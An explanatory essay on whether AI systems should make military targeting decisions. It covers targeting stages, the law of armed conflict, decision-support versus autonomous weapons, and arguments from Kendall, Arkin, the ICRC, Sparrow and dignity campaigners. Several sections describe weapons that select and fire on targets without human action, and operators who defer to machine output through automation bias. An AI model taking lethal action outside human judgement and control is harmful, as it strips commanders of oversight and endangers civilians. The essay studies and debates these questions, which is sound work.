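# Deciding when an AI system is better qualified than a human to take a military targeting decision

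## What a targeting decision consists of

A targeting decision is a decision that armed forces may attack a particular person or object, and that they should. For most of the history of war, soldiers and commanders made these decisions from what they saw and what others reported to them. Software is now used in many of them. It picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks buildings on target lists and, in some weapons, starts an attack with no further human action. Governments and armed forces therefore need to work out when, if ever, a machine is better qualified than a person to decide on an attack.

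The question became pressing in 2026, especially in the United States. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of a campaign that began in late February, and more than 2,000 in about a week, with AI tools managing much of the data. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but staffs prepare many strikes in advance and in parallel, so the average does not measure how long anyone thought about each one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". CNN, which reported the remark, added that the law holds commanders responsible for such decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

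Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said to "let the AI do it" once AI does a better job than a person of deciding whom to kill, on the condition that "you got to be confident of that" (*Let the AI do it*, Military Times, 2026). The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable its leaders face.

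An attack depends on several separate judgements, and a person or a machine can be good at one and poor at another, but Hegseth and Kendall both speak of deciding as one act.

### One truck, seven judgements

In an invented case, six soldiers guard the barrier at a checkpoint on a road outside a town in a country at war. A camera on a mast points down the road, and a small drone circles overhead. At four in the afternoon, a truck comes round a bend 900 metres away.

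A person or a system has to detect the vehicle, which means separating a moving object from dust, glare and the cars around it. The next step is to identify its type, in this case a six-wheeled flatbed with a tarpaulin over the load, not a bus or a fuel tanker. Both judgements are about what is physically there, and a good enough picture can settle them.

A picture may not show whose truck it is, because farmers, the army and the militia that the army is fighting all use the same model, and this one has no markings. The evidence is where the truck came from, who is driving it, and perhaps an intercepted phone call.

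Whether the vehicle is a lawful target is another separate question, and its affiliation is only evidence about the answer. A militia truck full of ammunition is a lawful target, and a farmer's truck full of onions is not. But the farmer's truck becomes one if it is packed with explosives and aimed at the barrier, whoever owns it. Soldiers may not attack an ambulance carrying wounded, even if it belongs to the enemy.

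Even if the truck is a lawful target, somebody must still weigh the civilian harm that stopping it could cause. A fruit stall stands beside the road 150 metres from the barrier, a bus is waiting in the queue, and if the load is explosive a hit could set it off. These risks affect which weapon to use and when to use it. The soldiers can fire warning shots, aim a machine gun at the engine, or ask for a missile from the drone. At 400 metres the road crosses an empty field, so firing there would endanger fewer bystanders than firing near the stall. But the soldiers would know less when they acted, because the driver would not yet have reached the sign that tells him to stop.

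The last step is release, the act of firing. It is a separate step because the facts can change after approval, as when the truck brakes before the weapon is fired.

An early mistake carries forward. If, hypothetically, the judgements of detection, type, affiliation and lawfulness were each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). A system's accuracy at recognising trucks therefore does not measure how accurately it decides whether to attack them.

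### Three legal duties

Three duties apply to these judgements under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) traces them to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and to customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. It governs the judgement of whether the truck is a lawful target.

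If the target is a military objective, the attack must also be proportionate. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the outcome does not by itself show whether the attack was lawful. The law also doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Armed forces deal with this by splitting the task, as Ekelhof (2018) explains in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. Staff use software to help estimate the likely damage around the target, and the commander uses that estimate to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

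Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. At the checkpoint they might include a second look through the drone's camera, a warning shot, or waiting until the truck has passed the stall. What is feasible depends on how much time the attacker has.

### Weeks, minutes or seconds

A planned strike gets the most time. Ekelhof, a legal scholar who observed targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, describes the NATO version as a cycle of six phases:

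1. The commander turns political guidance into objectives.
2. Staff develop and check possible targets, then rank them.
3. Specialists match a weapon or other means to each target and estimate the civilian harm.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns them to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the mission, in steps known as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.
6. Analysts evaluate the result, and what they learn goes back into the objectives.

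Ranking the targets is slow. Analysts can spend many months studying how the parts of an enemy system, such as an air-defence network or an oil industry, depend on each other. Other staff then check whether the intelligence is right, whether the target serves the commander's aims, whether the law allows the attack, and what would happen if the target were left alone. A board that includes legal and political advisers presents the case to the commander. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. If the truck were a planned target, analysts might have tracked it for weeks from a bomb workshop, and dozens of people would have shaped the decision before the crew fired.

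Some targets appear too late for that. Suppose the drone operator sees men loading drums into the truck an hour before it reaches the checkpoint. Armed forces call the response to such a target dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), which introduces the targeting doctrine reissued on 1 May, calls it a process "rather than a mission type". This suggests that the usual checks are done faster, but to the same standard. An article on the Australian Army's website The Cove imagines a commander who must answer for AI recommendations "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". One tool is meant to give US commanders new target options in seconds, according to the headline of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Producing options faster does not by itself give anyone more time to check them.

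In self-defence there may be no process at all. If nobody knows anything about the truck until it passes the stop sign 150 metres away at 60 kilometres an hour, the soldiers have nine seconds. They fall back on their training and their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis because there is less time to plan and fewer policy constraints apply. The three legal duties still hold, but far fewer precautions are feasible in nine seconds.

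### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Machines enter this sequence in two ways. A decision-support system finds, identifies, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces a definition of autonomous weapon systems that includes those a person can watch and override.

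At the checkpoint, a decision-support system draws a box around the truck on a screen and labels it "possible explosives", and the sergeant chooses what to do. A wrong label harms someone only if the sergeant believes it and acts on it. With an autonomous weapon, an officer switches on a gun at noon and sets it to fire at any truck that crosses a line without slowing. If the gun then wrongly identifies something as a target, it fires unless something stops it.

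With an autonomous weapon, the legal judgement is also made earlier. The officer made it at noon, about trucks in general, and by four o'clock a market may have filled the road. Blanchard and Bruun identify this as a particular worry about such weapons, because the longer they run and the more their surroundings change, the more likely the user's original assessment is to be out of date. The sergeant with the screen can see the market, but she has to contend with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. If she approves whatever the support system suggests, because she is rushed or because it has usually been right, the system works in practice much like an autonomous weapon.

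A single machine can fall into both categories. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator orders the launch, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system launches on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that settings and orders can decide the category as much as the hardware does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that software which chooses targets and directs drones onto them should itself count as an autonomous weapon if no person has to intervene. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

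### What the word "AI" covers

An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. Some classifications include the land mine, which reacts to pressure and, as a retired US officer told Task & Purpose, "cannot distinguish friend from foe". The systems called AI also have little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues from a survey of military systems that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. The examples below, most of them from that survey, show how much these systems differ.

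| Machine | What goes in | What comes out | Judgement it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence software (Phalanx, Patriot, Iron Dome) | Sensor tracks of fast incoming objects | A threat assessment and, in automatic mode, a launch | Detection through to release |
| Image recognition (South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile) | Camera images | A target to home in on | Detection and type |
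| Speech analysis (the US firm Primer) | Intercepted audio | A translation and a short summary | Whose it is |
| Scoring of people (Israel's Lavender) | Call patterns, social links, changes of address | A ranked list of individuals | Whose it is, and whether it is a lawful target |
| Language models | Reports and questions in ordinary language | Briefings, draft reports, suggested options | Potentially any, through the person who reads the text |

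These systems also fail in different ways. An image recogniser depends on the pictures its developers trained it on. The Cheongeom's makers cite more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed. Running time is a crude measure, since the variety of the frames matters more than their number, but it shows that the figure is less impressive than it sounds. A speech system may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Lavender infers its score from behaviour, so a person who is not a fighter can score like one. A language model can turn weak intelligence into a fluent paragraph. Such models are already close to operations. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform in wide use against Iran, has integrated Anthropic's Claude.

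Skill at one military task is also weak evidence of skill at others. Kendall flew in an F-16 under AI control and judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft, but that flight tested manoeuvring, not the seven judgements about the truck. His other example, a rifle range with pop-up targets, tests only some of those judgements, because whoever set up the range has already decided which targets are legitimate.

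### What machines already do

Machines have carried out the whole sequence for decades when defending against incoming threats. Phalanx guns on warships, Patriot batteries and Israel's Iron Dome can each search for a threat, evaluate and track it, fire, and check whether they destroyed it, with no person acting in between. People still decide in advance which kinds of object count as threats and whether to switch on the automatic mode. An incoming missile is also easier to judge than the truck, because it carries no passengers and there is no innocent explanation for its presence.

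Automation is more uneven against targets on the ground. CSIS finds that automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine, although a single small attack drone still typically takes three to six people to operate. Some Ukrainian drones carry a module that, if jamming cuts the radio link, completes the final approach to a target a person has already chosen. Other software nominates people and buildings as targets, estimates damage or suggests munitions. CSIS is inconsistent about whether any country has fielded a fully autonomous system. It states that no country has fielded a drone that handles everything from route planning to strike, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In all the systems described here, a human still judges whether expected civilian harm would be excessive, but with an autonomous weapon they may have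 to do so hours before the target appears.

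## The view that the better performer should decide

Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, would let a machine decide whom to kill once it is better at it than people are, and he would not reserve any of these judgements for people on principle. But at the July 2026 roundtable that Military Times covered, he said the machine has to start out better than a person at their best. He added that AI is never afraid or tired, and that many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer pull them over, since its programmers can tell it not to shoot. David Deptula, a retired general and dean of the institute that hosted the talk, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the sequence leading to a strike and AI that controls it, a distinction Kendall would drop once the machine is the better judge.

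*Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from Kendall's 2026 book *Lethal Autonomy*, argues that no ban on such weapons could work. A treaty would have to define what it forbids, and Kendall cannot find a workable definition. An air-defence system counts as defensive, yet it can shoot down an airliner. Target detection and planning can be automated by degrees, with no obvious place to stop. The only sharp boundary is the trigger, which in a modern weapon is a switch. A state could promise human approval but secretly let software close the switch. Inspectors could detect this only with design details and access that governments will not grant.

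Kendall also doubts that a ban would be wise. People have handed many unpleasant jobs to machines, and he sees no good reason to reserve killing and dying in war for humans. He would instead give designers, testers, buyers, commanders and politicians a legal duty to ensure that a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict, in some cases with strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. He suggests a stricter standard on civilian harm for machines than for people, and rejects a looser one.

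The view is that if a machine makes a particular targeting decision better than the people available, the machine should make it. Whether machines are better, or will be, is a separate factual question. Someone can accept the view and think machines are nowhere near good enough, or expect excellent machines and still want people to decide. The difficulty of enforcing a ban doesn't show who decides better, and a government that cannot inspect its rivals' weapons can still make a rule for its own forces.

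### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the fullest case for this view well before Kendall. The argument of Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) has roughly these steps:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war often enough to matter.
2. They do so partly because of fear, anger, exhaustion and the speed of combat.
3. A machine has no such feelings, does not tire, and need not protect itself.
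4. A machine could therefore break the law less often than soldiers in comparable circumstances.
5. Fewer violations would mean fewer dead civilians, so the research is worth pursuing.

Arkin thinks human conduct in war is poor enough that a machine could improve on it, though he does not expect the machine to behave perfectly.

### What the soldiers' survey measured

For the first step, Arkin relies heavily on a survey that a US Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). Officials told HuffPost that the team chose units that had seen the most combat. The results therefore do not describe US forces as a whole.

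About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the two groups combined thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

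These answers are disturbing, but none of them measures how often troops wrongly engaged a target. A soldier who kicks a man during a house search has committed an offence without making a targeting decision. The answers about rules of engagement come closer, though a unit can modify its rules in many ways. At the Pentagon briefing, the acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that troops had not acted on their angry thoughts (Wood, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, 2007). Her claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who reported mistreating people or property. It may be true of torture, but the published results on torture cover only opinions about it.

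Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans. All the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. This evidence is more relevant, but it counts witnesses together with those who took part, and one atrocity can have many witnesses.

The human record can also improve. A second survey in 2007 found similar levels of misconduct, and the general commanding US forces in central Iraq ordered ethics training. Leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from films such as *Platoon* with their soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared random samples from one brigade before and after the training.

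| What soldiers reported | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting or cursing at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaging property when not necessary | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hitting or kicking a non-combatant when not necessary | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Unit "modifies" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Unit "ignores" the rules of engagement | 3% | 2.6% |
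| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The changes in insults, property damage and willingness to report are too large to attribute to chance, but the other three changes are not. The study had no control group, so something else that happened during the deployment may explain part of the improvement. Even so, anyone who wants to show that a machine outperforms soldiers should compare it with soldiers who have had this kind of training, which costs very little. The training may do less to improve decisions to shoot, since answers to the two questions about rules of engagement, the ones closest to targeting, barely changed.

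### Which human failings a machine would lack

Arkin's second step has better support. Warner and colleagues found that the intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. On their scale of 0 to 45, each extra point raised the odds of mistreating people or property by about 7 per cent, so ten points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress did not predict misconduct once they controlled for combat intensity. Intense fighting seems to worsen the conduct of ordinary soldiers, whereas it could leave a machine's software unchanged.

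But besides fear and anger, Arkin's own list of causes includes unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify, and pressure from above for a high body count. All of these would remain if a machine made the decision. A commander who wants a higher body count can lower the score at which the software classifies someone as a fighter. If leaders adopt a policy of killing civilians, a machine will carry it out even without hatred, unless its makers let it refuse. Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to allow that.

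Removing emotion would also remove reluctance to fire. Arkin cites a Second World War study of 400 men in which only 15 per cent fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have disputed those figures, but if they are even partly right, soldiers' reluctance to fire, which a machine lacks, has saved lives.

The point about self-protection is more persuasive. At the checkpoint, the soldiers have nine seconds because waiting could kill them. A robot at the barrier could wait until the truck stopped or blew up. In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, Thorne (2020) retells two cases from Lucas Kunce, a Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. In one, Kunce's team killed a civilian who seemed to be throwing a grenade but was holding a shoe. In the other, a Marine shot a young girl in a car that the unit thought was a bomb. Thorne uses the cases to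 argue for better tools for soldiers, but they also show what a decision-maker that didn't need to protect itself could do differently.

Fleischman (2015), who opposes autonomous weapons, grants part of this view in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*. The paper describes how NATO aircraft over Kosovo in 1999, ordered to stay above 15,000 feet for the pilots' safety, bombed buses full of refugees after mistaking them for Serbian tanks. An aircraft with nobody aboard could have flown lower for a better look.

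It could have done so with a remote pilot, however. Much of the benefit comes from taking the person out of the vehicle, whoever makes the decision. Letting the machine decide adds a further benefit only where the radio link is too slow or the enemy jams it, or where the remote operator would judge worse than the software. Arkin thinks distance affects operators, and warns of "numbed killing" by drone crews in Nevada, almost halfway around the world from the people they hit.

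If the truck is carrying explosives, however, a robot that waits may let it reach the bus in the queue. The robot makes fewer wrongful engagements but misses more real targets, and some of those targets will kill civilians. Arkin hopes to save civilians without making the mission less effective, so the comparison has to include these deaths too.

Arkin's remaining reasons are that a machine could have better sensors, combine data faster, and avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit of fitting new evidence to what one already expects. His example of this habit is the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Fleischman, by contrast, cites the same disaster as the standard case of people trusting a computer's output, and partly blames a software error in coordinating radar data from three ships. Both may be right, since a crew that expects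 an attack is more likely to accept a display that seems to confirm one. A machine in the crew's place would not have shared their expectations, but it would still have received the bad data.

### Where Arkin would use such machines

Arkin's (2015) practical proposals are much narrower than the general argument. He would limit autonomous weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would use them in intense wars between states but not in counterinsurgency, to reduce the chance of meeting civilians. They would work beside soldiers, not replace them, and a person could override them while they were operating. He supports a moratorium until research settles whether civilians would benefit, and he is not against a ban if that benefit cannot be achieved.

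A machine has to understand less when its mission is narrow. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Burri's version of this argument, that a robot need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander deploys it only where it can recognise conditions that are enough to justify killing. This makes the factual claim easier to satisfy, but it also leaves much of the decision with the commander, who must judge whether the place and time are that simple and will stay that way.

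Arkin's limits would keep the machines out of the kind of war his survey covers. The survey comes from Iraq, a counterinsurgency in which soldiers met civilians every day. Where he would allow the machines, there are fewer civilians to save, and the survey does not show how soldiers behave there. A robot on its own can also hold fire without risk to anyone on its side, but it loses this advantage when it guards a squad, because the squad may die while it waits.

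Arkin did not claim that such machines already existed, and in 2010 he thought it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) calls better-than-human compliance attainable, but "not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems included telling fighters from civilians and recognising people who are out of the fight, such as those who have surrendered. His laboratory had tested its "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks, only in simulation. Machine perception has improved greatly since then, which makes his forecast more plausible. But his case describes what machines might do better, and includes no trial in which a machine and soldiers faced the same targeting decisions with the same information.

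### Could there be a duty to use the better machine?

Arkin wrote in 2013 that if robots would spare civilians, using them may be a moral imperative, not just permissible. He compares this with the support of Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, for precision-guided weapons in cities, and thinks the organisation contradicts itself by wanting to ban autonomous weapons. But with a guided bomb, a person chooses the building and the guidance makes hitting it more likely. An autonomous weapon also chooses the target, so an organisation can consistently demand guided bombs and oppose autonomous weapons.

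The legal argument for the same conclusion is stronger. The duty of precautions applies to choosing weapons and methods as well as checking targets. If two feasible methods would achieve the same military result, an attacker should choose the one expected to harm fewer civilians. Thorne, an Air Force officer writing at the Naval War College, adds a moral argument from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that unforeseen harm in war may be excusable but that soldiers must minimise the harm they can foresee. Software that predicts the effects of a strike makes more harm foreseeable, so a commander who leaves it switched off would have a weaker excuse for unforeseen harm.

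Suppose soldiers at a group of checkpoints wrongly fire on 40 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles, while a machine acting alone would wrongly fire on 20 and stop the same number of bombs. The commander seems obliged to use the machine because it would halve the errors.

But the commander could also give the soldiers the machine's warnings and leave the decision with them. If they then wrongly fire on 15 vehicles, the duty to take precautions favours using the soldiers with the software. Outperforming an unaided person therefore doesn't make the machine the best available option. Thorne similarly thinks an analyst working with AI is ethically preferable "at this time".

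The average can also hide conditions in which the machine does worse. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles come at night, and the machine wrongly fires on 11 of those and only 9 of the rest. The soldiers' error rate is the same at all hours, so they would wrongly fire on 4 at night and 36 by day. Because the duty applies to each particular attack, it favors using the machine by day and the soldiers at night. The duty also depends on what the commander has available and can reasonably believe. It does not oblige a state to buy a better weapon, and a good test score elsewhere may not justify trusting the machine on this road.

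A duty to let the machine decide can therefore arise, but only if the machine acting alone is the least harmful feasible option for the attack and no other rule or moral principle excludes it. Opponents dispute that the last condition is met. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that if sending soldiers would be permissible and autonomous weapons would be expected to kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is compatible with respect for persons. This argument supports a permission to use the weapons but not a duty. Sparrow himself accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted (Sparrow's *Robots and respect*, 2016).

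Kendall's test conflicts with the duty in some cases. If the best crews wrongly fire on 10 vehicles in 10,000, a machine on 20 and ordinary crews on 40, Kendall would keep the machine out of use because it does worse than the best crews. Yet using it in place of ordinary crews would spare 20 vehicles in every 10,000. The stricter test makes sense as a margin for error, because a machine may do worse in war than in trials. The margin would be harder to defend if commanders had good evidence of how the machine performed in the war itself.

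### Tonkens's reply

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens answered Arkin in *The Case Against Robotic Warfare* (2012). Tonkens agrees that any lethal robots armed forces build should behave ethically, but denies that better conduct in battle is enough to justify building them. A robot can obey every rule while fighting a war that its government should never have started, and governments may start such wars more readily if fewer of their own soldiers will die. Fleischman makes a related point about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he sees as a case where technological superiority made it easier to go to war. The ethicist Wendell Wallach likewise urges people to consider how these weapons change war as a whole instead of judging them piecemeal (*Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics*, 2015).

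The objection exposes a gap in Arkin's last step, because civilian deaths depend on how much fighting there is as well as on how carefully each side fights. If machines halved the civilian deaths in each war but governments fought twice as many similar wars, the total would stay the same. None of these writers measures how the machines would affect how often governments go to war, so their work can't show whether total civilian deaths would rise or fall.

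Arkin's defenders have two good answers to Tonkens's objection. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones also spare the attacker's soldiers, so the objection applies to them too, not only to machines that decide. And Arkin would keep soldiers on the battlefield, which preserves some of the political cost of going to war, though the robot would then lose its freedom to wait before firing. Tonkens's argument is most relevant to governments deciding whether to develop and buy these weapons. It gives a commander already at war, who can use either a machine or a crew, no reason to leave the decision with whichever is more likely to kill a civilian by mistake.

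## The view that people must decide however well machines perform

Some people would keep the decision with a person even if a machine were less likely to kill a civilian by mistake. One way to test their reasons is to imagine a machine that has only ever attacked lawful targets. Worries about jamming, bad data and mistaken identity would then no longer apply. Four arguments might remain: that the law requires a human judgement, that killing by machine shows no respect for the enemy, that it violates the dignity of the person killed, and that nobody would answer for a wrongful death. Campaigners often treat these arguments as one, but they rule out different things, and some of them depend on machine error more than they appear to.

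### The law addresses people

The legal argument comes mainly from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law works only through what people decide and do. Some rules name the people they bind. For example, several duties of precaution fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must determine whether the attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that decision. A machine can do technical work for them, but they must decide for themselves whether the truck at the checkpoint is a military objective.

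The ICRC applies the same principle to decision-support systems in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. The paper accepts that commanders may use software, and adds that their duty to assess all available information can be a reason to use it. But technical indicators cannot replace the legal judgement, and relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough. A sergeant who fires because the screen shows "possible explosives" has not made that judgement, which she would make by reading the label, watching the driver and considering the people at the fruit stall.

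This view does not forbid autonomous weapons. In the ICRC's analysis, a person always decides to launch the weapon, and the attack begins when that person activates it. That person must therefore judge, at activation, every strike the weapon might make until someone switches it off. The ICRC cites as a precedent a 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine. A person can make such a judgement only if few things can happen afterwards, so the ICRC wants limits on the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and wants no civilians nearby.

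The ICRC also wants two stricter rules in a new treaty, set out in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the general pattern, such as a shape or heat signature, that sensor data must match before the weapon fires. The second would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The truck would be off limits, because a truck becomes a military objective only through its use. The draft before states in August contained neither rule, and the UN talks ended in November with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

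The ICRC defends these two rules mostly by pointing to mistakes a machine could make. A sensor may confuse a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender with one about to raise it. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps their protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they take part in hostilities. The ICRC thinks no general profile can capture such differences. That may be true of any machine armed forces could build soon, but the perfect machine would, by definition, get these cases right. The officer could then be confident at noon that the gun would attack only lawful targets, which is much of what the ICRC asks of her.

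Proportionality judgments are harder to hand over to a machine. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so nobody can mark many of these judgments right or wrong, and it isn't clear what a perfect record would be. An article in Asia Times similarly separates technical accuracy from lawfulness. This part of the legal argument holds even if the machine performs excellently, though a commander could address it by setting strict limits on acceptable harm before activating the weapon.

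States also wrote these rules and can rewrite them. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. If machines came to outperform people, a government could reasonably ask why the law should still require human judgement. The ICRC also has ethical objections, but its legal paper leaves them aside.

### Sparrow's argument from respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow offers a moral reason to keep insisting that people decide. In *Robots and Respect*, he expects machines to struggle in cities for the foreseeable future, but he concedes that autonomous targeting is easier to defend in restricted settings where targets are easier to tell apart. Few civilians are present in anti-submarine warfare, and tanks, warships and air-defence radars have distinctive shapes and signatures. Within a defined area, machines might identify such targets more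 reliably than people do. The main remaining difficulty would be recognising an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight. A ship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew working to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one about to attack.

Sparrow then asks what could be wrong with a machine that got all this right. He takes his first premise from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that the rules on whom one may attack rest on respect for persons. On this view, even in war, people must direct whatever they intentionally do to someone at him as a subject, and not treat him as part of the situation. An attacker who asks whether a man is a civilian acknowledges that he might have a right to be left alone. If a machine chooses the man as a target, nobody has asked that question, and no particular person has decided that he should die.

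Sparrow recognizes that this argument is too hasty because it treats the robot as the killer, when an officer might be killing with the robot as she would with any other weapon. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with a robot. Sparrow observes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines rather than less uneasy about robots, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a harder comparison for him, because gunners often fire at people they cannot see and hardly anyone thinks this alone makes artillery illegitimate.

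Sparrow therefore adds that convention partly settles what counts as respectful treatment. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. He cites an American opinion survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and infers that most people see sending one as a profound disrespect for human life. On this view, even if the officer has a relationship with the people her robot kills, it is one of disrespect, so states have grounds to ban such weapons as evil in themselves.

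Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes reply that a missile causes the same death whoever or whatever fires it. Sparrow persuasively answers that if the robot is only the officer's means of killing, her means is the whole robot, including how it chooses targets, not just the missile it carries.

The appeal to convention is the weak point, and Sparrow admits that it leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". People got used to artillery and submarines, and he accepts that the argument would no longer hold if they got used to killer robots too. Public hostility to these weapons may depend partly on how well they perform. Someone who tells a pollster that robots should not kill may be picturing a robot that shoots the wrong person. If ten years of war showed that the machines spared civilians, opinion could shift, and on Sparrow's account using them would then become less wrong.

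Sparrow also objects to comparing machines with soldiers at all. In his view, the fact that others kill three civilians for every ten fighters does not excuse a commander who carelessly kills two, so the standard for protecting civilians should be perfection. He is right about carelessness, but careful soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes, and the law does not treat a reasonable mistake as a crime. A commander who picks the machine because it makes fewer such mistakes is taking care to protect civilians.

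### Dignity

Unlike Sparrow's objection, which depends on what people regard as respectful, the argument from dignity holds that every person has a worth that neither custom nor a majority can remove. Human Rights Watch grounds the right to life in this worth, and objects that machines would kill without being able to understand the value of a life. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, says people "wouldn't be seen by killer robots — they would be processed". The coalition calls this digital dehumanisation, which its *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* defines as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions or take actions that harm them.

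In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and demanded a ban (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He said some decisions must remain human forever, above all the decision to take a life. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, sets accuracy aside and argues that killing requires a conscience. Even if a person authorises the weapon, in Owuamanam's view, nobody chooses the particular death or is aware of it as it happens.

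Owuamanam also compares autonomous weapons to poison, which, he argues, states banned because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills. The comparison would fail for a machine with a perfect record, though the point about conscience would still hold. But that point also applies to much ordinary warfare. A howitzer crew ten kilometres from the target doesn't experience each death either, and has chosen its victims only in the sense that the officer at the checkpoint chose hers at noon. An opponent of autonomous weapons can accept this and condemn unobserved shelling too, but few campaigners do.

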